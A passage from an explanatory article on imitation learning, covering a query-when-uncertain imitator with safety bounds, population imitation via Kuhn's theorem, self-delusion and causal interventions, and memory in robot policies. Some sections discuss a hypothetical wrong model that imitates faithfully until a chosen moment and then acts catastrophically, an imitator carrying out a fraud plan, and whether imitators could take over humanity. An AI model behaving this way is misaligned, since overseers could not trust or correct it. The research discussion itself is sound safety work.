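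This result requires a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the person responds differently depending on whether the person or the imitator made a choice. If clients answered the same email differently because a machine had sent it, for example, events would unfold differently even if the imitation were perfect.

Unlike earlier guarantees, this one does not assume a limit on how bad a single mistake could be. Cohen and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people already keep most devastating events very unlikely. They think a rise from one in a billion to 1% should cause far more concern than a rise from 1% to 2%, since there may be a very good reason why a person almost never lets something happen.

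### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, she makes four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. Each client wants each feature with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Three clients and four features give twelve unknown probabilities with three possible values each, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 demonstrator models. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than a hundred times better than the client's own set does. A client who wants a Michelin star with probability 1 will therefore quit the first time a restaurant lacks one.

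With α at 10^(−14), the researchers ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps each. It asked the employee an average of 486.75 (± 52.63) times per run, and no client quit. At five of every eight steps, no client needs a restaurant and every model predicts that the employee does nothing. The other steps call for about 12,300 recommendations per run, so the employee made roughly 4% of them herself. The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. The models it had kept gave one combination of features for the second client probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

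The result is encouraging for learning without restarts, because a client who quits never returns. But it does not test whether imitation requires the history. The employee responds only to the latest input, which names the client, so an imitator that sees only that input could in principle match her just as well.

The theorems also can't explain why the imitator did so well. If all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10^50 in this example, but the cubes of 32,768 probabilities can't add up to more than 32,768 anyway. The bound on bad events falls below 1 only if the employee's own probability of causing the event is less than about e^(−6 × 10^19). The theorems show that the imitator eventually becomes accurate, but not when at this scale. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the prior weight disappointing and don't know whether a better bound exists.

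### What if the person is not on the list?

Cohen and colleagues accept that in many real settings no model on the list will match the person exactly. They hope a close approximation would be enough, so that if the best model on the list rarely causes some bad event, the imitator rarely causes it either, but they have not proved this. The list can be enormous, however. The first author, posting as michaelcohen (2021), adds in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that an imitator can be bigger than the person it models, which is an advantage over a program that must model a world containing itself.

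A longer list of models weakens the first objection but gives each model less weight. If every extra bit halves the weight, a program of a trillion bits starts with a weight of 2^(−10^12), and the bound on the number of questions becomes too large to be useful. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case in which a large bound reflects a real need to ask many questions. There are N models of equal weight and N decisions. At most decisions, one wrong model's output differs from all the others, and it is a different model each time. At one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong models output the same catastrophic action. The imitator can stay safe only by asking every time, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w*.

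Cohen agreed, but he thought real data would remove wrong models much faster. He guessed that at least half of the models with more prior weight than the true one would have failed to predict the paragraph he was writing. If each question removes half of the wrong models, twenty questions are enough to remove a million. Christiano accepted that this might hold for a while, but replied that the argument would then rest mostly on an unproven assumption. He was more concerned about a wrong model that predicts the person perfectly until a well-chosen moment, because no earlier observation counts against it. Cohen expected such models to start with less weight than one that always predicts faithfully, because they must compute both what the person would do and when to deviate. Christiano was unconvinced, because a program that contains another is sometimes the shorter of the two.

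Computation is a separate problem, because Step 2 can keep up to 1/α models and the imitator needs a prediction from each of them at every turn. The theorems are useful only if α is smaller than w*, so the imitator may have to run more than 1/w* models. The travel agency avoids this because the imitator can track its twelve probabilities separately. Christiano expected efficient learning systems to run a single model most of the time, in which case running many would multiply the computation needed. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher in the discussion, thought a practical system could still consider several plausible models. Kosoy suggested, among other ideas, training a second network to make the opposite prediction and seeing how much harder that was, but described these ideas as nowhere near a solution.

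Averaging the models' predictions and never asking the person would be easier, but it would give up the protection. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) study agents that pursue a reward while a penalty keeps them close to a purely predictive imitator. Language models are commonly trained this way. They argue that if the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which averages over models in this way, staying close to it does not guarantee staying close to the person.

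Every full-history imitator also has to generalise from one history to another. A history grows with each turn, so the imitator never sees the same one twice and can't simply count what the person did last time. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's algorithm, the demonstrator models determine how the imitator generalises. For example, the receptionist's two models both made predictions after "tea, coffee, tea", although the imitator had never seen that sequence. The imitator queries the demonstrator when the kept models generalise differently, but not when they all make the same mistake.

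The worst case, which needed almost ten billion trajectories, shows that no algorithm can generalise well to every possible person. Full-history imitation therefore relies on people responding to their past in fairly regular ways.

### One person drawn at random

A perfect full-history imitator of a whole population starts without a commitment to any particular member. A theorem that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1953 makes the resulting agent easier to picture. It compares two ways a player can behave randomly in a game. With a *mixed strategy*, the player randomly draws a complete plan before the game starts, with a choice for every situation that might arise, and then follows it. With a *behaviour strategy*, the player makes a new random choice at each decision.

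Kuhn proved that mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent when the player has *perfect recall*, which means she remembers everything she knew and chose at earlier moves. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) states that a game has perfect recall if and only if, for every mixed strategy, some behaviour strategy reaches each point in the game with the same probability. Many textbooks state only that perfect recall is sufficient.

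Drawing a demonstrator from a population amounts to playing a mixed strategy, since the draw fixes a whole way of responding. (If a person sometimes tosses a coin, one can imagine that all the tosses took place in advance and are part of the plan.) A full-history imitator plays a behaviour strategy and has perfect recall of the conversation. The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* give the formula that connects them. After history h, the probability of output y is

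(weight of the plans that could have led to h and choose y there) / (weight of the plans that could have led to h)

Suppose a hundred demonstrators answer two questions, "Can you drive?" and "How do you get to work?" Fifty drive to work, 30 can drive but take the train, and 20 can't drive and take the train. An imitator that conditions on its earlier answer says yes to the first question with probability 0.8. After a yes, 80 demonstrators remain, and 50 of them drive to work, so it answers "I drive" with probability 50/80, or 62.5%. After a no, the 20 who remain all take the train, so it always says it takes the train. The imitator therefore gives each pair of answers with the same probability as a randomly chosen demonstrator.

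Per-query imitation loses the correlation between the two answers. It answers "I drive" half the time regardless of what came before, so in 10% of conversations it claims both that it can't drive and that it drives to work. The lecture notes use the same kind of case to show why recall is necessary. A player plans to go left twice or right twice, with equal probability, but forgets the first move before making the second. Choosing randomly and separately at each move cannot reproduce this plan.

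Conversely, any behaviour strategy is equivalent to a random draw among complete plans, provided the player never faces the same decision point twice in one game. A full-history imitator meets this condition because its history gets longer every turn. A per-query imitator faces the same decision point whenever a question recurs. It may answer "Leeds" once and "York" the next time, which no fixed plan for answering questions could do.

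A perfect full-history imitator of a population therefore behaves like one member of it for the whole interaction, without needing a mechanism that selects a member at the start. This makes it more coherent than a series of newcomers, but it can also follow a harmful plan through to the end. If one clerk in a thousand would carry out the fifty-payment fraud described earlier, the full-history imitator completes the fraud in one run out of a thousand, even when the invoices contain no sign of it.

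Foo and Schipper extend Kuhn's theorem to players who discover new possibilities during the game, and so can't start with a plan for every situation. Perfect recall still guarantees an equivalent behaviour strategy, as long as the players don't invent past events to explain how they reached their current position. The converse no longer holds in general.

### What accurate imitation implies about safety

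A catastrophe usually takes many steps, so an argument that imitators are safe has to cover whole sequences of events as well as single answers. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to distinguish from any person. Since an advanced imitator is likely to imitate people well, they conclude that it would very probably not do this.

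Cohen and Hutter also answer six opposing arguments. One, drawn from a story by Gwern Branwen, directly concerns conditioning on the past. An imitator of human writing might infer from its own recent outputs that it is in the middle of a story about a machine that takes over the world, and continue accordingly. They reply that the imitator would still be predicting what a human author writes next. An author can describe a takeover in a fictional world without knowing how to carry one out in the real one.

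Another objection to their first observation is that perhaps nobody has ever controlled all of humanity only because nobody has had the means. No record shows how a person behaves after suddenly acquiring such power, and some people might well use it to subjugate everyone else. Extinction seems less likely, because almost anything a person might want from power requires other people to be alive. The objection still weakens the broader inference from good imitation to safe behaviour, since an imitator can match people in every recorded situation and remain untested in this one. If the models kept by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator disagreed about what the person would do, the imitator would hand the decision back, and the outcome would then depend on the person who answered.

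## Whether an imitator should learn from its own earlier outputs

A full-history imitator treats its own earlier outputs as the demonstrator's. This keeps its answers consistent in the Leeds and York example, but the imitator picked "Leeds" at random, while the demonstrators who said it live there. If demonstrators act on knowledge missing from the record, the imitator can treat its own guesses as if they were based on that knowledge.

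One way to avoid this is to keep the history but treat past outputs as *interventions*, the imitator's own actions, which give no evidence about anything that came before them. The imitator still learns from how the world or its partner responds.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game involving two boxes. A prize is equally likely to be in either box, and a frog is in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is opens that box. Recordings of many games show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. In the recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

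An imitator trained on these recordings opens each box with probability 1/2, the best match possible without the expert's knowledge. If it picks box 1, its model predicts the prize with certainty before the box is opened, because every recorded choice of box 1 led to the prize. It would predict the same for box 2, but the true probability is 1/2 for either box. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

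The chain-rule argument for full-history imitation doesn't apply here because it assumes that the other side responds only to what the two sides have exchanged. The contents of the boxes depend on a hidden arrangement that also determined the expert's choice. A variable like this, which influences both an action and its result, is called a *confounder*. The imitator therefore finds a frog in half of its games, although no recording contains one.

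### Seeing a choice and making one

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses a lawn sprinkler to illustrate the difference between evidence and intervention. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery. Someone who sees that the sprinkler has run for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about the rain, but someone who sets it to run for ten minutes does not. The probability that the pavement is slippery is P(slippery | ten minutes) in the first case and P(slippery | do(ten minutes)) in the second, where the *do-operator* marks a value that somebody set.

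To calculate with it, one writes the joint probability as a product in which each variable depends on its direct causes. One then deletes the factor for the variable that somebody set. For the boxes, let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened and o what was inside. The product is

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

When the expert acts, an observer can use the middle factor to infer the prize's location from the expert's choice. The imitator chose without knowing θ, so it must drop the middle factor for its own choices. The probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays at 1/2 until the box is open, when the contents determine the location through the last factor. An imitator that follows this rule learns from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

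If the record includes θ, the two calculations agree, because the choice adds no information about θ. Ortega and colleagues also expect little harm when the observations alone reveal most of the hidden variable. They point to a parallel in the brain, where the motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command so that the brain doesn't attribute the movement to an outside cause. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

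### When the feedback is unreliable

The delusion matters more when the imitator has to choose repeatedly. Suppose the prize stays in one box for the whole game and both boxes stay closed. After each choice, a light indicates with 80% accuracy whether the choice was right. The expert knows where the prize is but picks the right box only 90% of the time. The imitator first picks box 1, and the light indicates that this was wrong.

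An imitator that counts its own choice as evidence compares two products:

- Prize in box 1: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09
- Prize in box 2: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04

It therefore gives box 1 a probability of 0.09/0.13, or 0.69. An imitator that treats its choice as an intervention leaves out the 0.9 and the 0.1, so it compares 0.10 with 0.40 and gives box 1 a probability of 0.10/0.50, or 0.20.

Each then chooses as the expert would, given these probabilities. The first picks box 1 again with probability 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.65. For the second, the probability is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.26. If both happen to keep choosing box 1 and the light keeps indicating that it is wrong, they move further apart:

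| Bad signals in a row for box 1 | Own choices as evidence: prize in box 1 | Picks box 1 next | Own choices as interventions: prize in box 1 | Picks box 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

When the imitator that counts its own choices as evidence picks box 1, it becomes more confident in that box even when the light then indicates that it is wrong, because the choice multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the bad signal divides them by only 0.8/0.2 = 4. It can therefore settle permanently on the wrong box. The imitator that ignores its own choices eventually locates the prize and picks the right box 90% of the time, as the expert does. A per-query imitator would keep picking each box half the time.

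A less reliable expert would cause less trouble. If the expert picked the right box only 70% of the time, a choice would multiply the odds by 2.3, and one bad signal would reduce the probability of box 1 to 0.37.

At each turn, an imitator that treats its past choices as interventions draws a value of the hidden variable from its current probabilities and acts as the expert would if that value were true. In the example, with probability 0.20 the imitator acts as if the prize were in box 1, and otherwise it acts as if the prize were in box 2. This is *Thompson sampling*, a method for choosing among options while still learning about them. It keeps trying an option as long as that option has a reasonable chance of being the best. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the causal argument alone and note that it converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

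They illustrate the two policies with five slot-machine arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the rest 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6. The imitator that counts its own pulls as evidence settles on a wrong arm in two of the three printed runs, while the other imitator finds the best arm in all three. However, one run contains 18 identical pulls in a row. With the stated probabilities, neither imitator should pull any arm with probability above 0.6, so such a streak would occur about once in ten thousand attempts. The runs probably come from a policy that favours one arm more strongly than the policy described, and are more useful as an illustration than as data.

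### Latching

Engineers had seen this behaviour in machines before they had this explanation for it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) recount in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that several teams gave imitation-trained driving systems a record of past actions and found that the systems repeated their most recent actions, which researchers call *latching*. In different studies this affected steering, braking and acceleration.

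Swamy and colleagues first studied a five-arm version of the box problem, in which one arm is correct for the whole episode and the feedback is sometimes wrong. They varied the reliability of the expert and of the feedback, and gave each imitator 2,000 pulls in each of 100 trials. They calculated the two sets of probabilities directly instead of training neural networks, once with the imitator's own pulls as evidence and once without.

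Without its own earlier outputs, the imitator matched the expert at every setting except the one where feedback was right exactly half the time and so carried no information. When those outputs were included, it matched the expert only at some settings. At others it repeated its first pull indefinitely and succeeded at the chance rate of one in five episodes. A small change in either reliability could switch it between these outcomes. It succeeded over a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes, as the comparison of 9 with 4 in the box example suggests.

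The researchers then trained networks to control two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. In each run, the expert knew the target speed, which was chosen at random. With HalfCheetah, the imitator saw only whether its current speed was above or below the target. With Ant, the target was hidden from the imitator for the first 200 steps. The expert scored 560 with HalfCheetah and 300 with Ant. Some imitators received only the current state, while others received the last five states and the four actions between them.

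Swamy and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with *DAgger*. In DAgger, the imitator controls the robot, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the imitator trains on those answers. Behavioural cloning did poorly when given only the current state and even worse when also given the history. After nine rounds of DAgger, adding the history caused no comparable drop in performance. Later in each run, the DAgger imitators with history predicted the expert's actions better than those without.

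DAgger also had more data. On HalfCheetah it used 180 of the imitator's own runs in addition to the 25 demonstrations that both methods received. The extra data might explain some of DAgger's advantage, but it can't explain why adding history made behavioural cloning worse.

Training on the imitator's own runs helps because the imitator chose its earlier actions without access to the target speed. Those actions add no information about the target beyond what the imitator had already observed, so a network trained to predict the expert's answers learns to rely on the feedback, which does add information. Swamy and colleagues prove that an imitator trained this way can match the expert's average performance in the long run if it can recover from early mistakes and the history eventually reveals the hidden variable.

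### Asking the expert after the imitator has acted

Ortega and colleagues propose a general training scheme on the same principle. Each training episode goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a value for the hidden variable and shows it to the expert, but not to the imitator.

2. The imitator gives a probability to every possible action and draws its own action from these probabilities.

3. The expert names the action they would have taken. The imitator's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. The trainer then discards the expert's action, and the imitator's own action stands.

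4. The world responds to the imitator's action. The imitator has also predicted this response, and its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to what actually happened.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends. The paper calls step 3 *counterfactual teaching*, because the expert's action never takes place, and step 4 *factual teaching*.

An example with 1,000 training games shows why this works for the boxes. The imitator starts with box 1 in every game. The prize is in box 1 in 500 games, and the light gives a bad signal in 100 of those. In the other 500 games, it gives a bad signal in 400. The trainer then asks the expert for the next choice in all 500 games with a bad signal. The expert picks box 1 in 90 of the 100 games where it holds the prize and in 40 of the 400 where it doesn't, which is 130 out of 500, or 26%.

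In 1,000 recordings of the expert starting with box 1, the prize is in that box 900 times. A bad signal follows in 180 of those 900 games and in 80 of the other 100. The expert then picks box 1 again in 162 of the 180 games and 8 of the 80, which is 170 out of 260, or 65%. Both figures are accurate predictions of the expert, but only the first describes games in which the imitator made the earlier choice.

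The scheme resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. Ortega and colleagues explain that DAgger was meant to help an imitator that reaches situations missing from its training data, so it helps less as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert. The bias from a hidden variable remains however much data the imitator has.

Recordings alone are therefore not enough. If the imitator picks box 2 where the recorded expert picked box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after picking box 2. The trainer can't switch to a recording that starts with box 2, because the prize may have been in a different place when the expert made it. Even a collection of every possible sequence has this problem. Ortega and colleagues left the problem unsolved in 2021 and expected any solution to need assumptions about the hidden variables.

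Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), addresses this case with a different statistical method. It assumes that the expert can see part of what is hidden, and it uses the history to recover information about that part. Shao reports that the method outperformed earlier ones on simulated airline ticket pricing and robot control.

Language models pose a further difficulty because either party might write any given word. Ortega and colleagues suggest that such a model would have to learn to handle each word both as something it reads and as something it has written. A sequence of three words, each with two possible values, has 8 possible histories, or 64 if the model also tracks who wrote each word.

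A simpler remedy, which needs no expert, is to train the imitator further on its own outputs, labeled with how they turned out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a game in which the player must open a padlock with 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches are the same in every game, but the other five change, and only the expert knows them. A small model trained on the expert's games learned to expect success whenever it had flipped the last switches. The researchers then let the model play, labeled its failed games as failures, and trained it further on the results. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's predictions of success with what happens, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773.

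The model opened the padlock only slightly more often than before, in 17.1% of games compared with 16.3%. The extra training mostly corrected the model's predictions and did little to improve its play. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training a text predictor on its own outputs to turn it into an assistant may reduce delusions in the same way, but they tested only small models on simple games.

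### Facts about the speaker and facts about the world

An imitator that treats its past outputs as interventions can contradict itself. In the Leeds and York example, suppose the imitator has said "Leeds" and its partner asks again where it lives. If it doesn't treat its first answer as evidence about the hidden home town, it again answers "Leeds" with probability 0.7 and "York" with probability 0.3. It then contradicts itself as often as an imitator that sees only the current question, even though it reads the whole history.

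The same kind of inference misled the imitator about the boxes and kept its home town consistent. In both cases, the imitator inferred from an output what would have caused a demonstrator to produce it. The cases differ in whether the hidden variable already had a value that the imitator's output could not change. The prize was in one of the boxes before the imitator chose, but an imitator of a whole population has no home town until it names one, and naming one can fix its home town for the rest of the conversation.

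A remark by Ortega and colleagues about causal order supports this distinction. If a stagehand instead waited for the player's choice and then put the prize in the chosen box, the choice would determine θ, and the probability of θ given do(a) would equal its probability given a. They make this point about the boxes, but it also applies to a speaker's identity. A real person already has a home town when they name it, but for an imitator the answer comes first. An imitator can therefore treat all its outputs as interventions and remain consistent, as long as it uses a causal model of its own situation and not of the demonstrator's.

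Their own account of language models does not separate the two cases. In their example, a user supplies the first and third words of a sentence and the model supplies the second. The hidden variable is anything about the human experts that the model can't observe, such as an intention or an emotional state. They don't count the second word as evidence about this variable. That is right for the user's mood, since the model's own word is not evidence of it, but it would be wrong for the identity of the character that the model is speaking as.

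The grammar of a sentence doesn't show which case applies. "I live in Leeds" is about the speaker, but if the imitator is meant to imitate a particular woman who lives in York, she still lives in York after it says "Leeds". A single output can also bear on both kinds of fact. Douglas and colleagues describe a language model that guesses "Maxwell" when asked who wrote a research paper, then treats Maxwell as the author in everything that follows. This is coherent for the character it is playing, since people who name an author usually believe what they said, but the guess has no effect on who wrote the paper, which was settled before the conversation began. To get both right, the imitator would have to take into account that its character named Maxwell while leaving open who the author is.

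Counterfactual teaching needs the same distinction. Suppose the expert lives in Leeds, the imitator has answered "York", and the trainer asks the expert for the next answer to the same question. An honest expert says "Leeds". If 70% of experts live in Leeds, their answers teach the imitator to say "Leeds" 70% of the time whatever it said before, so the training makes it inconsistent. The trainer could instead ask the expert to continue as someone who lives in York, but the instructions would then have to specify which of the imitator's earlier statements to accept and which to correct.

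Evidence about the speaker can also mislead if the imitator differs from everyone in its data. Douglas and colleagues give an example in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later picks, and every other sequence loses. The data come from players who pick at random. Two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model that predicts a winner's first move picks a heart with probability 2/3. But if it started with a diamond and kept predicting a winner's moves, it would pick two more diamonds and be certain to win.

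The model treats the first diamond as the move of a random player, who would probably not follow through. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. It arises because the model was asked to play like a winner, whereas an imitator asked only to play as the population does would correctly play at random. Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually fixes the problem, raising the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a model that moved first improved its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of this training.

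### A different model at every turn

An imitator that is unsure which model of the person is correct can contradict itself for a related reason. This problem came up in 2019 in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post that suggested imitating a household with the single most probable model of its behaviour. Michael Cohen, who wrote the post, replied with a version that keeps many models. When the humans choose an output, the imitator updates the probabilities of the models. When it is confident enough to choose for itself, it draws an output from their weighted average and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

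A commenter pointed out that this could make the imitator inconsistent. Two consecutive outputs might come from different models, one in which the weather is good and another in which it is bad, so a user who asked about the weather twice could get different answers. Cohen agreed and said he hadn't noticed the problem.

He fixed this by sampling all the outputs between one human choice and the next jointly, which is equivalent to sampling one model and following it until the next human choice. Each model can also store the results of its random choices in memory. If it makes up a story about its childhood, for example, it can stick to that story later.

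Suppose the imitator gives a probability of 0.7 to a model whose speaker lives in Leeds and 0.3 to one whose speaker lives in York. Joint sampling makes all its answers agree until a human next chooses an output, after which the imitator draws a model again. If the human's choice had nothing to do with home towns, the new model names a different city from the old one with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Cohen acknowledged this remaining problem, but expected it to become rarer as the humans stepped in less often and thought it should be avoidable.

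For data from several households, he proposed putting an identifying number before every input, so that a user can specify which household to imitate. The household is then no longer a hidden variable, so whether the imitator treats its own outputs as evidence or as interventions doesn't matter for identifying it. Anything that varies within a household, such as who is at the keyboard, stays hidden.

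The algorithm that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda published in 2022 also ignores the imitator's own outputs when it weighs which model is correct, so it treats them as interventions for that purpose. But each model's predictions still depend on those outputs, so a single model of the whole Leeds and York population will follow one "Leeds" with another.

The published version doesn't need to sample a model at each turn, because it acts without asking the person only to the extent that the models it has kept agree. If one model always answers "Leeds" and another always answers "York", the imitator asks the person. The reply rules out one model, and the imitator's later answers are consistent with that reply.

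The theorems about this algorithm don't cover the prize and frog examples. They assume that the person's choices depend only on the recorded history and the current input, whereas the expert with the boxes also knows where the prize is.

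## The case for keeping part of the past

The expert in the box game acts on knowledge that no record contains. In robot learning, by contrast, the record often contains what the robot needs, along with thousands of camera images that it doesn't need. A policy trained on the full record can do worse than one that sees only the latest image, so many engineers try to keep only the parts that are relevant to the decision.

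### What a decision needs

*Chronos* gives the example of a robot that takes a cup away, inspects it and puts it back exactly where it was. The camera image can look almost the same before and after, but the robot should pick up the cup only the first time. As the first section explained, the current observation is then not enough. In symbols, let o_t be the newest image together with the robot's joint readings, H_t the sequence of these up to now, and π* the demonstrator's policy. There can be two histories for which

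o_t = o'_t but π*(H_t) ≠ π*(H'_t)

In one of the same paper's simulated tasks, a robot moves a block from a pad to the centre of the table, presses a button, and then has to return the block to its original pad. By then the scene no longer reliably shows where the block came from. The paper's policy, which keeps a memory of the whole run, succeeded in 98% of 100 trials. A much larger robot model without such a memory had a published success rate of 11%, and two small imitation policies had 0%.

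The policy doesn't need much memory for this task. It is enough to know which pad the block came from and how far the task has progressed. Such a summary, s_t, is a sufficient statistic in the sense introduced earlier if, together with the current input, it predicts the demonstrator's next output as well as the whole history does:

P(y_t | h_t, x_t) = P(y_t | s_t, x_t)

An imitator that receives a sufficient statistic can match the demonstrator as exactly as one that receives the full history.

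A summary of the past can hold enough information for the current action but too little for later ones. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that sees which of two sides to grasp an object on and which of two slots to place it in, and then waits. Neither cue affects what the robot does while it waits, so an empty summary would be sufficient for that step, but the robot will need both cues later. It must carry two bits of information until it grasps the object, one bit until it places the object, and none after that. If the slot will be shown again before the placement, the robot can forget it in the meantime.

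Their general rule is that two histories can share one memory if they call for the same behaviour now and after any continuation that could follow both. They prove that, under a technical condition, a policy uses the least memory needed to reproduce the demonstrator exactly if it remembers only which group of interchangeable histories the current one belongs to. Memory can therefore leave out facts that don't affect what the demonstrator chooses to do. In one task, an object had one of up to 512 hidden weights, which changed how the arm moved but not the expert's choices. With 512 weights, the trained policy's memory held only 0.03 bits during the grasp.

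The proof assumes that the history determines the expert's behaviour, so it doesn't cover experts with private knowledge, like the one in the box game. It also doesn't show that a policy will learn what to store. On two standard memory tests, none of the 32 training runs that required remembering two or three bits for 100 steps passed Li and colleagues' check for sufficiency.

### Windows and running summaries

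The simplest rule is to keep only the last few observations. Anything earlier is lost, even if the whole task depends on it.

Lengthening the window is an obvious remedy, but it can make a policy less successful in unfamiliar conditions. Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026), in *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration*, tested this with a simulated bar whose centre of mass isn't visible. The demonstrator lifts the bar in the middle, and if it tilts, sets it down and grips it again nearer the heavy end. Once the bar is down, the tilt that showed which end was heavy is no longer visible. The researchers trained policies on 75 demonstrations with three centres of mass. A policy with a window of two steps, about 0.2 seconds, lifted bars with those centres of mass in 85.6% of trials and bars with new ones in 21.7%. With a window of 16 steps, success on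 the familiar bars was again 85.6%, but on the new ones it fell to 6.7%.

They did better by keeping the short window and adding one number, an estimate of the hidden property. A second model predicts how the object will move, and the robot adjusts the estimate whenever the prediction is wrong. This raised success to 96.7% on the familiar bars and 30.0% on the new ones. A wrong estimate can also cause new mistakes. When a real robot had to put a soft pouch into a frame, the estimate improved success from 40.7% to 66.7%, but it sometimes changed too slowly after the pouch tilted. The robot then tried to insert the tilted pouch, which the policy without an estimate never did.

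A network with a *recurrent summary* learns during training what to remember. At each step, it computes a new internal state from the previous state and the newest observation. In *Chronos*, an error late in a demonstration can change what the network learns to store early on. This policy succeeded in an average of 73.6% of trials over seven memory tasks, compared with 11.2% for the large model without memory and 50.8% for an even larger model with separate memory modules. The comparison is rough because the paper took the other models' scores from published reports and did not retrain those models under identical conditions. Memory wasn't enough for every task. The policy succeeded in only 2% of trials on a task that required reading digits and pressing buttons the right number of times, partly because it couldn't read the digits reliably.

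A learned summary may store the wrong things, because training rewards whatever predicts the demonstrator's recorded actions. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that nothing in training stops a network that reads the raw history from relying on a misleading variable if that variable predicts well. Its method uses a causal diagram to decide which variables the policy may use. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) instead stores the whole history, and the policy retrieves only the most relevant parts at each step. The paper reports clear improvements over methods that shrink the memory in advance.

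### Key frames and notes

Another approach is to keep a few images of important events, called *key frames*. In *BPP*, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, checks once a second whether such an event has just occurred, for instance whether a drawer is now open. The policy receives the current image and the key frames so far. The researchers compared this with a policy that saw only the current observation and with one that saw past images taken at regular intervals. They used a real two-armed robot and four tasks that require memory:

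- searching two cabinets of drawers for a key
- putting two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl and then pressing a button
- swapping one of two mugs in a coffee machine for another
- sorting a stack of coloured pieces and then rebuilding the stack in its original order

| Task | Current observation | Regular past images | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
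| Mugs | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Stacking | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 53.6% |

When the policy used only the current observation, the robot opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly, or pressed the button after one handful. With regular past images, it sometimes carried an empty gripper to the bowl and went through the motion of dropping marshmallows, as if replaying a demonstration.

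Keeping only key frames discards everything between the chosen events, and someone has to decide which events count for each task. The detector that picks out these events can also be wrong. When it mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful one, the robot pressed the button too early. The detector takes three to five seconds to respond, which was sometimes too slow for the mug task, where success rose from 60% to 70% when the researchers supplied the right image themselves. A single image may also fail to show why a grasp went wrong, so *BPP* suggests that learning from failed attempts might require short clips.

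Written notes are more compact than images. A vision-language model can keep them up to date, recording for example that the salt is already in the soup, and the policy reads the latest version. Notes lose whatever is hard to put into words, like the exact position of an object now out of sight. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier robot system whose developers found that text alone did not capture everything needed for planning. In some systems, only a high-level planner reads the memory, and it passes short instructions to a controller that has no memory. *BPP* points out that such a controller can't complete an instruction that itself requires memory.

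Dashora and colleagues use the vision-language model only during training, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a large model while it works. The model marks the parts of past images that matter, and a small network learns to compress them into a summary. The researchers report that the robot succeeds more often this way than with key frames selected during the run. But a person still has to write the questions that determine what the large model marks. The summary is also a list of numbers, which people can't read directly as they can notes or images.

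### Committing to several actions at once

*Action chunking* gives a policy some consistency without memory. The policy receives one observation, chooses the next several actions together, and carries out some or all of them before it receives another. In the drawer-opening task described earlier, a chunk of twenty actions can include the demonstrator's whole pause and the pull that follows.

The actions are consistent only within a chunk. In the corridor from the first section, a clone that commits to ten steps at a time would walk straight for ten steps and might then turn around. It also can't react to anything that happens during a chunk until the chunk ends.

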